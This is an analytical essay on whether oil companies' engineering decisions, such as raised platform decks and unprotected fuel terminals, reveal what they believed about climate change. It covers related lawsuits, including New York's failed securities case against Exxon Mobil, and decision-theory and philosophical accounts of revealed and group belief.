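If raising the Troll platform is evidence that Shell took warming seriously, leaving a plant unprotected should count as evidence that a company did not. Oil companies had buildings in the north with no margin for a warmer climate, and an environmental group has sued two of these companies over storage terminals it considers exposed to flooding.

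### The frozen ground at Norman Wells

Imperial's Derick Nixon wrote in 1991 that recently completed northern structures had no allowance for warming. He thought engineers might give warming "some consideration" in future structures, according to the Los Angeles Times. He was writing about northern construction in general and did not single out Imperial.

Burgess and Riseborough record that the pipeline south from the Norman Wells oil field belonged to Interprovincial Pipe Line, not Imperial. Interprovincial's engineers had planned for ground that thawed, heaved as it froze, or slid downhill, but not for a change in the climate.

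The omission is less surprising given when the pipeline was designed. Nixon and MacInnes reported in *Application of pipe temperature simulator for Norman Wells oil pipeline* (1996) that the line had run successfully for ten years. Its designers must therefore have finished by about 1986, the year Ken Croasdale took over the team that studied warming for Imperial, so they could not have used the team's later research.

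They were also following normal practice. According to the IPCC's *The Regional Impacts of Climate Change*, permafrost engineers commonly designed for the warmest year in the previous 20. This rule happens to leave some margin for warming. If a town's yearly average temperature typically differs from its long-term mean by about 1.5 degrees, the warmest of 20 years would usually be nearly 3 degrees above the mean. At Nixon's steep rate of 0.2 degrees a year, warming would use up that margin in about 14 years. The IPCC suggested that engineers might need to revise the rule.

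An owner who did expect warming could also wait without immediate harm. In a simulation from *Effect of Climatic Warming on Pile Creep in Permafrost*, the ground deep along a pile barely warmed for the first 10 to 15 years, and the pile began to sink faster only after that.

Norman Wells is therefore poor evidence that Imperial disbelieved its researchers. A structure that Imperial designed after 1991 with no allowance for climate change would be much better evidence, but the newspaper did not report one.

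### Exxon Mobil's terminal in Everett

The Conservation Law Foundation, a New England environmental group, sued Exxon Mobil in 2016 over an oil terminal on the Mystic River in Everett, Massachusetts. According to WGBH (2017), the group claimed the company had ignored requirements to keep the site from discharging pollutants into the river in heavy weather. Federal law lets private groups bring such cases if they believe the authorities have failed to enforce the rules.

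The foundation argued that Exxon Mobil had broken two laws by failing to account for climate change at the terminal: the Clean Water Act, which requires a site like Everett to have a permit for what it discharges, and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which governs hazardous waste. In a claim that did not depend on climate change, it also accused the company of exceeding the pollution limits in its permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Settles Oil-Terminal Lawsuit With Environmental Group* (2023).

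Exxon Mobil first argued that the foundation had no right to sue. Judge Mark Wolf rejected that argument in September 2017. The company then asked the court to wait for the Environmental Protection Agency, which was considering whether to renew a permit that had expired in 2014. The trial court agreed to wait, but an appeals court reversed that decision in July 2021, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. ExxonMobil Corp*.

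The appeals judges accepted that the agency's expertise might help in choosing between climate models. But they thought a new permit would be "largely irrelevant" to whether Exxon Mobil had violated the existing one. They also said it was speculative whether the agency's decision would explain how "good engineers would respond" to the models. The case would depend on that engineering question, which no court ever answered.

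In 2022 Exxon Mobil argued that the case no longer mattered because it had stopped storing and selling petroleum at Everett and had removed the remaining liquids. An agreement to sell the property had fallen through. The two sides reached a settlement in December 2023 that included an enforceable ban on using the land for bulk fossil fuel storage again. The foundation pointed out in *CLF Settles Landmark Climate Lawsuit Against Exxon* (2023) that the company had announced the closure just before it was due to hand over evidence.

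Exxon Mobil may have had reasons other than flood risk to close the old terminal, though the timing looks suspicious. In a statement to Bloomberg Law, the company admitted nothing about flood risk. It said it took its environmental responsibilities seriously and had been cleaning up the property.

### Shell's terminal in Providence

The foundation brought a similar case in 2017 against Shell Oil Products US and related companies over a fuel terminal in Providence, Rhode Island, and that case has gone further. The Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation, Inc. v. Shell Oil Products US* records several rulings on what Shell must disclose and what the foundation will have to prove.

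In February 2025 a magistrate judge allowed the foundation to question a Shell witness on "metocean" matters, the weather and sea conditions that engineers use in design. In May the court ordered Shell to answer questions about its "knowledge and intent" regarding particular flood and storm risks in designing, building and operating the terminal. The court rejected Shell's argument that its general documents on climate change were irrelevant to one terminal. But it refused to make Shell admit what was "possible", calling this "irrelevant speculation".

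Shell's main defence concerns the wording of its permit. In 2024 Rhode Island issued a new general permit for storm water from industrial sites, which explicitly required operators to deal with climate change. Shell argued that the state would not have needed to add this duty if it had already existed, and asked the court to throw out three of the foundation's claims.

The court refused in December 2025. The older permit required "Good Engineering Practices" and "Best Management Practices", and the state might have added the new language only to spell out what those terms already meant. Deciding this would require evidence about what regulators and the industry understood at the time. Shell asked the judge to reconsider and lost in March 2026. In May the court granted the foundation's request to unseal records. The database listed no trial or settlement as of early November 2026.

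The foundation is also suing Shell over a terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. In June 2025, a judge there refused to pause the exchange of evidence, according to the foundation's announcement, *Judge Rejects Shell's Attempt to Stall CLF Climate Lawsuit* (2025).

Shell may have protected its Troll gas platform while neglecting the neighbours of its Providence terminal, but different companies within the group ran the two sites. Changing a working terminal also costs more than raising a platform at the design stage.

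The terminal suits also weaken a common argument about the platforms. The foundation accuses Exxon Mobil and Shell of knowing about the risk and doing nothing. If that is true, the companies left terminals exposed to a danger they believed in, so a lack of protection does not by itself show that a company doubted the danger. The foundation needs separate documents to show what the companies knew.

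### Design evidence in the climate-damage suits

Cities, counties and states have brought a larger group of cases, which seek money for the effects of climate change or penalties for deceiving the public. Unlike the foundation, their lawyers cite engineering to argue that a company that adapted its equipment to warming must have known warming was coming, and so misled people when it expressed doubt.

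San Mateo County in California made this argument in 2017, when it sued Chevron, Exxon Mobil, Shell and others. The preparations listed in its complaint include several patents for Arctic equipment. Exxon patented an icebreaking cargo ship and a tanker in 1973, Chevron and Texaco patented drilling platforms in 1974, and Shell patented another platform in 1984. The complaint also lists the change Norske Shell made to Troll in 1989.

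Troll is an example of a company designing for climate change, because Shell itself gave rising seas as the reason. The patents are much weaker evidence. Companies were already exploring the Arctic in the early 1970s, when Imperial began drilling in the Beaufort Sea, and they needed ships and platforms that could survive the existing ice. Icebreakers would also be less useful if that ice melted. The 1973 and 1974 patents predate Exxon's earliest known temperature projection, from 1977.

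Shell's 1984 patent came late enough that its inventors could have considered warming, but a platform built to resist ice has the same ordinary explanation as the other patents. A court would need more evidence to count any of them as a response to climate change, such as a memo in which the inventors or their managers discussed a longer season of open water. Croasdale's team at Imperial did discuss a longer season, but only after 1986.

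Citing the patents alongside Troll adds examples but makes the argument easier to attack, because a defence lawyer can challenge the icebreaker patent first and then invite the court to doubt the other examples.

### Where the damage suits stand

No court has yet had to decide what the platforms prove. The companies have argued for years that state courts should not hear these cases, and that argument has reached the US Supreme Court in *Suncor v. Boulder County*.

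The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy, a Canadian oil company. Colorado's highest court allowed them to pursue claims under state law. The companies asked the U.S. Supreme Court to reverse that ruling, calling the claims "avowedly interstate and international in scope", according to Law360's *State Climate Change Tort Tracker*.

The Supreme Court agreed on 23 February 2026 to consider whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries from emissions that cross state and national borders. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Climate Litigation Updates* (2026) reports that the justices added the question of whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case at this stage. If they decide they do not, the Colorado ruling will stand for now.

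The Supreme Court heard argument in the Boulder climate case on 5 October 2026. The Trump administration urged the justices to end the suit, and the justices asked tough questions about its future, according to Thakore and Kim (2026) in *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*. Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the outcome.

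Some of the other cases have kept moving. In November 2025 a Connecticut judge rejected all of Exxon Mobil's motions to strike that state's consumer fraud suit. *New England's Climate Litigation Surge* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that suits by Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Maine are also getting past the procedural stage. In May 2026 a Hawaii judge refused to pause Honolulu's case while the Supreme Court considered Boulder's.

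An industry group's tally, the Manufacturers' Accountability Project's *MAP Case Tracker* (2026), is less encouraging for the plaintiffs. It listed 37 suits in February 2026 and "zero successful cases". That figure is less damning than it sounds, because courts had finally dismissed six suits and the other 31 were still active. The group belongs to the National Association of Manufacturers, which also started the Global Climate Coalition.

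If the companies win in the Supreme Court, they will win on the question of which law applies. The justices do not need to decide whether anyone at Shell or Mobil believed the sea would rise.

### New York's case against Exxon Mobil

One case did reach a verdict on how an oil company's internal planning compared with its public account. In October 2018, New York's attorney general accused Exxon Mobil of misleading investors about how it prepared for future climate regulation. The case was about money, not sea level or permafrost.

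The central issue in the dispute was the proxy cost of carbon, a price on emissions that a company assumes in its planning to represent possible government policies. A government might tax carbon, subsidise wind farms or require more efficient cars. The planner assumes that these policies together will have the same effect as a charge of, say, $60 on every ton of carbon dioxide, rather than predicting each one.

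Exxon Mobil told the public that it assumed a carbon cost of $60 a ton in wealthy countries in 2030, rising to about $80 in 2040. Underwood (2018) alleged in *Complaint* that the company's internal planning guide for business units listed only $40 for 2030 until June 2014, and that until June 2016 the company instructed planners in the guide to leave carbon costs out of their main forecasts for poorer countries.

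The gap could be wider on an individual project. For an investment at its refinery in Antwerp, Belgium, the company applied the $40 to only 35.6% of the emissions, an average of $14.24 a ton. For a project emitting a million tons a year, the 2030 bill would be about $14 million, compared with $60 million at the public figure.

Most of the money at stake was in Alberta, where companies extract heavy oil from sand, a process with high emissions. Underwood alleged that Exxon Mobil had understated the future costs of 14 projects there by more than $25 billion in total. At one site, Cold Lake, the company's planners had noted that using the public figure would shorten the field's economic life by 28 years. Managers told them to assume instead that Alberta's existing charges would continue.

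In a 2010 email, the company's greenhouse gas manager described the internal figure of $40 as low and wrote that $60 was "likely more realistic". A year later he suggested that the company align the two figures, and a colleague replied that Rex Tillerson, then the chief executive, had "seemed happy with the difference previously".

### Why New York lost

Justice Barry Ostrager heard 18 witnesses over 12 days and, on 10 December 2019, ruled for Exxon Mobil on every claim. The state did not appeal. The company's lawyer attached the full decision to a letter to a federal appeals court in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey* (Anderson, 2020).

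Ostrager accepted the company's explanation that it used two different numbers for two purposes. Forecasters used the proxy cost to estimate how far climate policies would reduce the world's demand for oil. Lower demand meant lower expected prices and revenue for every project. Planners separately estimated what each project would have to pay for its own emissions. They could use the figures in the internal guide, but the company told them to use better local information if they had it. Alberta, for instance, charged companies for only part of their emissions.

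Before the first witness testified, the state conceded that Exxon Mobil used both a proxy cost and project-level emission costs. That left it arguing that the company had led investors to confuse the two. In a 2014 report, Exxon Mobil said it required its businesses to include emission costs "where appropriate", and the judge, Ostrager, thought this was enough to distinguish the project costs from the proxy cost.

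The judge read the public statements generously in places. In 2016 Tillerson told shareholders that the company's price of carbon "gets put into all of our economic models" for investment decisions. A listener could easily have thought that planners added $60 or $80 a ton to each project's expenses, and the judge acknowledged that a Wells Fargo analyst apparently did. The 2010 email is also hard to reconcile with the view that the two figures were unrelated measures, because its author treated them as rival estimates.

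But New York also had to show that the difference would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and its evidence for this was poor. It called no investor who claimed to have been misled. The Wells Fargo analyst did not read the 2014 reports until about a year after they came out, and he recalled learning nothing new from them. He rated the company's shares "outperform" throughout.

One of the state's experts, Peter Boukouzis, took 27 of the company's financial models and replaced the project costs with the higher proxy costs. The projects still earned an average return of 12.7%, and at least 19 of the models had not been used for investment decisions. A planner from Imperial showed that Boukouzis had misunderstood some of the models and had doubled or tripled parts of his results.

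Another expert, Eli Bartov, looked for falls in the share price when the truth supposedly came out. He found one that was statistically significant by the usual standard, after the Los Angeles Times reported in January 2016 that California was investigating the company. The company's expert replied that the article was about climate science and did not mention proxy costs. Ostrager added that shares may fall on news of any investigation, whether or not the company has done wrong.

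### What the judge left open

Ostrager's verdict concerned disputed statements from late 2013 to 2016. He did not rule on Mobil's advertisements of the 1990s, Lee Raymond's speeches or the grants to groups that questioned the science. He wrote that he did not intend to absolve Exxon Mobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change, and that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". The company's supporters still sometimes cite the verdict as if it cleared Exxon Mobil of deceiving people about climate change.

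The judge also did not rule on what anyone at the company believed about warming. The main New York law in the case does not require proof of intent, and the state dropped its two claims of ordinary fraud near the end of the trial. A proxy cost would have been weak evidence of those beliefs anyway, because it is a forecast of what governments will do, and an executive who did not believe in global warming would still need to plan for a carbon tax.

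The trial is more useful as a warning about comparing a company's public and private numbers. The $60 and $40 figures seemed to contradict each other until planners testified about how they used each one. Mobil's engineers have never had to explain their half metre at Sable under oath.

### Evidence gathered to win a case

Lawsuits can expose documents that a company would never publish. New York investigated for three and a half years and obtained millions of pages, and the trial made scores of internal models and memos public. Reporters using the Glenbow Museum or the Texas archive could read only what the companies had donated or left behind, and they could not make anyone answer questions.

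Lawyers quote the parts of these documents that help their case. Massachusetts quoted seven internal documents from 1979 to 1984 in its suit against Exxon Mobil, and in December 2020 the company's lawyer listed what the state had left out (Anderson, *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*). The worst omission was from a 1980 memo, which the state's lawyers had used to argue that Exxon compared the effects of warming to "nuclear holocaust or world famine". The memo reports a workshop's view that the problem was "not as significant to mankind" as either.

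The state had not mentioned that a summer intern wrote another of the documents. A 1982 briefing warned that the effects might not be reversible, but also called major changes in energy use "premature".

Both the state and the company's lawyer quoted a 1981 memo selectively. The state quoted its remark about possibly "catastrophic" effects, and the lawyer complained that the state had left out the author's view that effects in 2030 would probably be "well short of catastrophic". The two remarks are compatible, because the author was worried about what would happen after 2030.

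All seven documents are about research or policy, and none is a specification for a platform, pipeline or terminal. Even a full trial of these passages would therefore leave the engineering largely unexamined. The Everett case might have revealed some of it, but the case ended before Exxon Mobil had to hand over its files. The public still does not know whether the company's engineers ever calculated how high a flood the terminal could withstand.

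## What a protective measure reveals about belief

Many readers treat the half metre at Sable as better evidence of what Mobil believed than anything the company published, because a company can publish claims it doubts but has little reason to buy unnecessary steel. Economists and philosophers have studied for a century what such choices can prove. A belief inferred from what someone does, rather than from what they say, is called a revealed belief.

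### From bets to beliefs

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Someone who would pay at most $30 for it seems to think the chance of rain is 30%. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti both used bets to measure degrees of belief. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes de Finetti as saying that a person's probability for an event "is revealed by the conditions under which he would be disposed to bet".

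A ticket's price is a poor measure of belief if the buyer can't afford to lose. Ramsey therefore started with an event the person doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin toss. Suppose someone would be equally happy to win a car on heads and a bicycle on tails, or the reverse. They must then think heads and tails are equally likely. Ramsey could use this event, with its probability of one-half, to measure how much the person valued different prizes. He could then work out how likely they thought other events were from the bets they would accept.

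The American statistician Leonard Savage turned the idea into a theorem in 1954. He listed conditions that consistent choices should meet. One of them is that a person who would rather bet on rain than on snow for a large prize should also prefer rain for a small prize. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they were maximising

expected utility = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(outcome in *s*),

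where *p*(*s*) is the probability of each possible state of the world and *u* is the value, or utility, the person places on what they get in that state. If an outcome has the same value in every state, only one set of probabilities fits the person's choices.

### A market that reveals expectations fairly well

Some financial contracts come close to Ramsey's bets. *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2019) examines weather futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which pay out according to the temperature at an airport over a month. Summer contracts are based on cooling degree days, the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F. A day that averages 85°F adds 20 to the month's total. Each degree day is worth $20, so a trader who buys a July contract at 300 degree days pays $6,000 and receives $6,600 if the month ends at 330.

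The price before the month begins is therefore an estimate of how hot the month will be. In the last two weeks before the month, it also reflects weather forecasts, so Schlenker and Taylor used the average price from the fourth week before each contract month, when nobody can forecast the weather and traders rely on what they think is normal for the season. They covered eight American cities from 2001 to 2020.

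Prices for the summer contracts rose by an average of 2.4 degree days a year, or roughly 50 over the whole period. Degree days measured at the airports rose by about 3 a year, which is not significantly different given how much the weather varies. Winter contracts, which count the need for heating, fell by about 1 degree day a year. Across cities and months, prices followed the projections of climate models more closely than they followed local temperature records. The exception was February in the north-east, where traders priced in a cooling trend that recent research on Arctic air had suggested but the older model projections did not include.

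Few people trade a month ahead, so some of these prices could be stale. When the researchers dropped the contracts whose prices had not moved that week, about half the data, they found similar trends. They also got much the same result for summer using prices from anywhere between one and six weeks ahead.

This market is informative because the payment depends only on temperature and people can bet either way. A trader who thinks the warming trend is an illusion can sell summer contracts and profit if they are right, as a VoxEU column on the study pointed out. Some buyers and sellers are companies insuring themselves against bad weather, and they may accept a slightly unfavourable price. That could shift prices overall, but it would create a false warming trend only if the companies accepted steadily worse terms every year.

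Even here, prices are weaker evidence of belief than people sometimes claim. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don’t Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* cautioned that investors might recognise warming as it happens without believing the more extreme long-term forecasts. Prices also don't show what traders think is causing the warming, since a trader who blamed the sun would pay as much for a July contract as one who blamed carbon dioxide.

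Choosing the deck height of a gas platform is a very different kind of bet. The owner makes it once, for a structure that may stand for 25 or 70 years, and nobody can bet against it. Outsiders usually don't know what the extra height cost or how much damage the owner expected it to prevent.

### The threshold probability

Raising a deck is an operational hedge, a costly step a company takes to limit its own loss if a feared event happens. Suppose the hedge costs *c*, the event has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and the hedge would prevent a fraction *r* of that loss.

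Without the hedge, the company expects to lose *p* × *L* on average. With the hedge, it pays *c* for certain and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The hedge therefore saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average, and is worth buying when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).

The quantity *c* / (*r* × *L*) is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of harm at which the measure is worth its cost.

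Suppose a platform costs $3 billion, the reported price of Troll, and raising it costs another $15 million. The $15 million is invented because the real figure is not public. If the extra height would fully protect the platform from a rise in the sea that would otherwise destroy it, the threshold is 15 ÷ 3,000, or 0.5%. If it would avert only a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 15 ÷ 300, or 5%. The threshold is also 5% if the extra height works perfectly but the higher sea would have only a one-in-ten chance of destroying an unprotected platform.

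The table shows the average saving from the same $15 million measure for owners with different beliefs.

| Owner's probability of the harm | Saving if the measure averts the whole loss | Saving if it averts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3 million | $0.3 million |
| 1% | $30 million | $3 million |
| 5% | $150 million | $15 million |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | $150 million |

An owner who puts the chance of harm at one in a thousand would not spend $15 million to avoid an expected loss of $3 million. If the measure gives full protection, paying for it rules out near-total disbelief. But an owner who thinks the chance is 5% and one who thinks it is 50% will both pay, so the higher deck doesn't reveal which estimate its owner held.

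Mobil's 1997 advertisement fits within that range of beliefs. It stated that scientists "cannot predict with certainty if temperatures will increase", according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone who thought warming had a 5% chance of damaging a platform and someone who thought the chance was 95% could both have written that sentence, and both would have approved the extra height.

An observer could learn more about an owner's beliefs from the size of a safety margin than from its existence. Suppose the first half metre of height costs $5 million and averts a tenth of the $3 billion loss, while a second half metre costs another $5 million and averts only a further hundredth. The first is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above about 1.7%, and the second if it is above about 17%. An owner who buys only the first probably believes the probability is between those figures. Doing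 this calculation for Troll and Sable would require the costs and benefits of different deck heights, which are not public.

The simple formula also leaves out time. Companies value a future loss at less than a present one, and a rising sea does most of its damage late in a platform's life. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a $3 billion loss in 20 years is equivalent to about $644 million today, which raises the threshold for full protection from 0.5% to 2.3%. Fear of disaster lowers the threshold, because an owner who dreads the deaths of a crew or a ruinous loss may pay for protection even when it costs more than it saves on average.

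### Why choices do not separate probability from loss

The formula uses only the product of the probability and the loss, so a 1% chance of losing $3 billion and a 10% chance of losing $300 million justify the same spending. To infer an owner's probability from the spending, an observer has to assume a figure for the loss, which may include contracts, lives and reputation as well as the structure itself.

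Even with better accounting, a bet may not reveal what the bettor believes. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert on a foreign election who believes one candidate will win but detests him so much that money would mean nothing to her if he won. She will therefore not bet on him, and anyone who reads her bets as forecasts will expect him to lose.

Baccelli's main example is Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that he thinks has an even chance of killing her. If she lives, $100 is worth 100 to him and $9 is worth 9. If she dies, he will become cautious, and $100 will be worth only 10 to him and $9 only 3. He can choose between a bet that pays if she dies and a bet that pays if another event occurs, which has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. When the prize is $100, he bets on the less likely event, because 10% of 100 is more than 50% of 10. When the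 prize is $9, he bets on her death, because 50% of 3 is more than 10% of 9. An observer would think he had changed his mind about which event was more likely, although his beliefs stayed the same.

Mr Smith's bets look inconsistent, which might alert the observer, but Baccelli shows that the problem can also be invisible. The person who doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails may give each side a probability of one-half. They may instead give heads a probability of one-third and value every prize twice as much when heads comes up. Both explanations fit the same indifference, because ⅓ × 2 equals ⅔ × 1. More bets can't show which is right, because a change in the values can always cancel a change in the probabilities. Savage arrived at a single set of probabilities by assuming that value does not depend on the state of the world. When Karni and Schmeidler dropped that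 assumption within his framework, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, the probabilities were no longer unique.

The assumption is doubtful for oil companies. If the seas rise quickly, governments may also restrict fossil fuels, and an old platform might then earn less. An owner who expected both could rationally spend little on protecting the platform. Another owner who expected the same rise in sea level might also expect gas to replace coal, and so spend more.

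Theorists have proposed several solutions. Some hold that choices reveal probabilities only when people can influence the event itself, because what they give up to make it more or less likely shows how much they care about it. Baccelli argues that this influence is not strictly necessary, but an oil company choosing a deck height has no such control over the sea. Others also accept people's statements about their beliefs as evidence. In his 2015 article, Baccelli concludes that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as what people would prefer in hypothetical situations.

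The oil companies' internal papers provide additional evidence of what they believed. Duane Levine's script for Exxon's board and the primer that Mobil helped write in 1995 contain direct statements about the climate. Private statements can be insincere too, but the people who wrote them had less to gain from misleading colleagues than from misleading voters. A deck height is useful mainly as a check on such papers, because it shows that someone was willing to spend money preparing for the possibility they describe.

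### Other reasons to pay

A protective measure may also bring benefits unrelated to the feared event. If these are worth *b*, the measure is worth buying when *p* × *r* × *L* + *b* > *c*, and the threshold falls to (*c* − *b*) / (*r* × *L*). In the illustrative case of full protection, a side benefit of $10 million lowers the threshold from 0.5% to about 0.17%. A side benefit of $15 million lowers it to zero, and with a larger one, even an owner who was certain the sea would never rise would still raise the deck.

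A permit can easily be worth the cost of a protective measure, because every month of delay on a billion-dollar project is expensive. Europipe's owners included their protections partly to win German approval, and Sable's consultant was writing for a government review. These companies may also have believed in the danger, but the protections can't prove that they did.

An engineer who applies a standard safety margin relies on the judgement of the committee that wrote the standard, and may have no opinion of their own about the risk. Bassem Eid's remark that he used "the engineering standards of the day" at Sable suggests something like this. It makes the half metre better evidence of what engineers generally considered prudent than of what Mobil expected.

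**Insurers** can have a similar effect by charging more for an unprotected structure or refusing to cover it. Insurance companies took part in the 1994 inquiry into North Atlantic storms, so they were interested in the question. However, the reporting on the four projects mentions no insurer that demanded an allowance, so this reason is possible but lacks direct evidence.

In a joint venture, a company with a 10% share pays 10% of the cost and bears 10% of the loss, so its threshold is the same as the operator's. But a partner that thinks a measure is pointless may still pay without complaint. Its share of the illustrative $15 million measure is $1.5 million, and a dispute that delayed the project could easily cost it more. Exxon's share of Europipe, or Imperial's of Sable, is therefore weaker evidence of what the company believed than writing the specification would be.

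Recent storms change the conditions engineers expect, but not necessarily their views on greenhouse gases. Shell's Bob Bea and Chris Graham remembered worsening storms and waves around the time of the Troll decision. An engineer who attributed the storms to a natural cycle would still want a higher deck, as would one worried about the sinking seabed.

The written reason is therefore more important than the height. Mobil's specification attributes the half metre to global warming, and Shell gave rising seas as its reason at Troll. Without those statements, an observer could not connect either platform's height to climate change.

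### Whose belief it is

A protective measure reveals most about the beliefs of the people who chose it. At Sable, a consultant probably supplied the half-metre allowance for sea-level rise and Mobil's engineers adopted it, while other employees wrote the advertisements. Saying that "Mobil believed" the sea would rise therefore requires some rule for when these people's beliefs count as the company's.

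Philosophers disagree about when a group believes something. Broncano-Berrocal describes the main division in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*. Summativists hold that a group can believe something only if at least one of its members does. Their opponents think a group can have a belief that none of its members shares. Others doubt that groups have beliefs at all and think they only adopt positions.

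According to one popular theory, a group believes whatever its members openly agree to let stand as the group's view. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to this theory in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), using a lightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe that smoking causes cancer, but for financial reasons they agree that the company's official position will be that it doesn't. Under the theory, the company would sincerely believe its denial and could not be lying. Lackey takes this as a decisive reason to reject the theory. If she is right, an oil company can't come to sincerely doubt climate science just by adopting that doubt for its advertising.

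Lackey's alternative depends on a group's operative members, the people with authority over the question. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) explains that, on this view, a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members do and their combined reasons are not substantially incoherent. The second requirement could matter for a platform. If half the engineers wanted a higher deck because they expected human-caused warming, and the rest because they thought the storms were natural and would continue, their reasons would partly conflict.

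Other philosophers accept mixed reasons more readily. Brown, in *Group Belief for a Reason*, argues that a group can believe something for a reason even if none of its members believes it for that reason. On this view, rising seas could be Shell's reason for expecting trouble at Troll because the company announced that reason, even if its engineers were thinking mainly about storms.

The operative members may also carry different weights. In Broncano-Berrocal's example, a group counts each expert's opinion as five points and everyone else's as one, so two experts who say yes outvote eight others who say no, by ten points to eight. An oil company that followed such a rule would believe its climate scientists over most of its board. But companies don't usually write down such rules, so someone who wants to convict or acquit a company can choose weights that produce that verdict.

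*Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) applies these ideas to a fictional fossil fuel company. Its scientists report to the board that climate science is reliable and the danger serious. The directors sincerely believe climate science is a socialist ploy, and they pay for an advertisement calling it poorly understood. Hormio concludes that the company is lying even though the directors are not, because the scientists are the operative members on whether the science is reliable, while the directors have authority only over how to respond. A company may depart from what its experts know if it can give a coherent rationale, such as new evidence, but ideology is not enough.

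Hormio's invented company is a simpler case than the real ones. Most of Exxon's internal papers that took a position on human-caused warming both acknowledged it and expressed doubt. Before the 1999 merger, Exxon's scientists had no authority inside Mobil, so Mobil's advertisements have to be compared with what Mobil's own staff wrote. Hormio's argument fits Lee Raymond's 2002 speech much better, because Raymond contradicted a conclusion that one of his company's scientists had helped to summarise for the IPCC.

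Hormio's rule may be a good way to decide whether a company has misled the public, but it cannot reveal what Raymond privately thought. It also limits what the design documents can prove. Mobil's engineers had authority over how to design a platform, and their decision that a half-metre rise "may be assumed" was a judgement about sound engineering, not a forecast.

### The companies' defence

Exxon Mobil's spokesman Alan Jeffers, the former coalition chairman William O'Keefe and Exxon's former climate adviser Brian Flannery made versions of the threshold argument without the mathematics. O'Keefe told the Los Angeles Times that companies "always take into account a range of possible outcomes" before investing billions, and that they had not dismissed the possibility of more warming. Jeffers said of the Arctic research that rising sea levels were "just one" of many scenarios the company's researchers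 had considered. Flannery told the newspaper that such precautions in the north became "a part of what you do".

Flannery and O'Keefe were defending their own careers, and Jeffers was paid to defend the company. Their argument is still sound for engineering in general. A company that prepared only for what it thought probable would build platforms that failed in unusual storms. Whether the argument excuses the advertising depends on what the companies told the public. They claimed that the science was uncertain, that the models were unreliable and that governments should wait.

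The defence works well for statements that nobody knew how large the warming would be or how soon it would come. Engineers add margins because of this sort of uncertainty. If they knew exactly how high the sea would be in 2024, they could design for that height and leave out the extra steel. Ken Croasdale applied the same reasoning when he told Imperial not to invest based on the scenarios but to plan for the bad outcomes.

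A platform's deck height is not evidence for or against Mobil's claim that nobody knew what role human emissions played in climate change.

### Models good enough for planning

The defence is harder to sustain on climate models. In 1999 Raymond said climate projections were based on unproven models or "sheer speculation". The Los Angeles Times points out that Exxon's executives were dismissing the same models that Croasdale's team had used to study Imperial's Arctic operations.

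Planners can reasonably use a model they don't fully trust. If a precaution is worth taking at a 5% risk, a model with a 20% chance of being roughly right is enough to justify it. The threshold for commissioning a study is even lower. On a $3 billion project, a $100,000 study is worth having if there is a 1% chance that it will prevent a $10 million mistake. Running the models therefore shows only that Imperial did not consider them worthless.

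But Raymond came close to calling the models worthless. Sheer speculation gives no more reason to fear a high sea than a low one, so it can't raise anyone's probability of harm above a threshold. Croasdale's team got definite results from the models, including a forecast of a longer drilling season. An honest chief executive could have said that the models were too weak for regional forecasts but good enough to identify risks. Imperial wrote something very similar in 1991.

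Raymond was talking about the quality of the models, not about what governments should use them for. That weakens the defense that he was speaking about policy, where a country may want stronger evidence before restricting fuel than an engineer wants before adding a margin. His supporters could also say that he was speaking about Exxon, not Imperial, and seven years after Croasdale left. The gap in time is a weaker defense, because scientists had improved and tested their models during those years.

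### One standard of proof for platforms and another for the public

Critics' most serious charge is that the companies protected their own property against a possible risk but argued that governments should wait for greater certainty before protecting everyone else. The contrast is sharper because designers add height early to avoid the enormous cost of raising a deck later. Shell's 1988 report had warned that waiting carried a similar risk for the climate.

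The companies' reply is that the two decisions have very different costs. O'Keefe told the Los Angeles Times that coalition members were certain mandatory emission cuts would have "a clear negative impact", including unemployment, higher energy prices and a lower standard of living. The threshold formula supports the form of this argument. Suppose, for illustration, that an emissions policy costs a country $100 billion and would avert a tenth of the damage from climate change. If the total damage would be $1 trillion, the policy would avert $100 billion, which only equals its cost, so the threshold is 100% and waiting for certainty would be correct. If the total damage would be $5 trillion, the policy would avert $500 billion, and the threshold is 20%.

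A demand for certainty is therefore reasonable only if the cuts cost about as much as the harm they would prevent. The coalition never showed that they did. One of the economists it hired has since said that its studies intentionally ignored the costs of failing to act, and nobody can calculate a threshold without an estimate of those costs. O'Keefe's certainty is also a problem for his own side, because predictions about jobs and energy prices came from economic models, which the coalition treated with none of the caution it urged about climate models.

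The reply is also weak because much of the harm falls on people who do not own oil companies. If the damage in the illustration is $5 trillion, the policy costs the country $100 billion and saves it up to $500 billion, so the country should adopt it if the chance of harm is above 20%. If an oil company would bear $2 billion of that cost, and only $100 million of the averted damage would have fallen on its own platforms and refineries, the company would lose $1.9 billion from the policy even if the harm were certain.

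A company concerned only with its own profits would therefore oppose the policy whatever it believed about the climate, so its lobbying is no better evidence of its beliefs than its deck heights are. Such a company may also leave a storage terminal exposed to floods if most of the spilled oil would end up on its neighbours' land.

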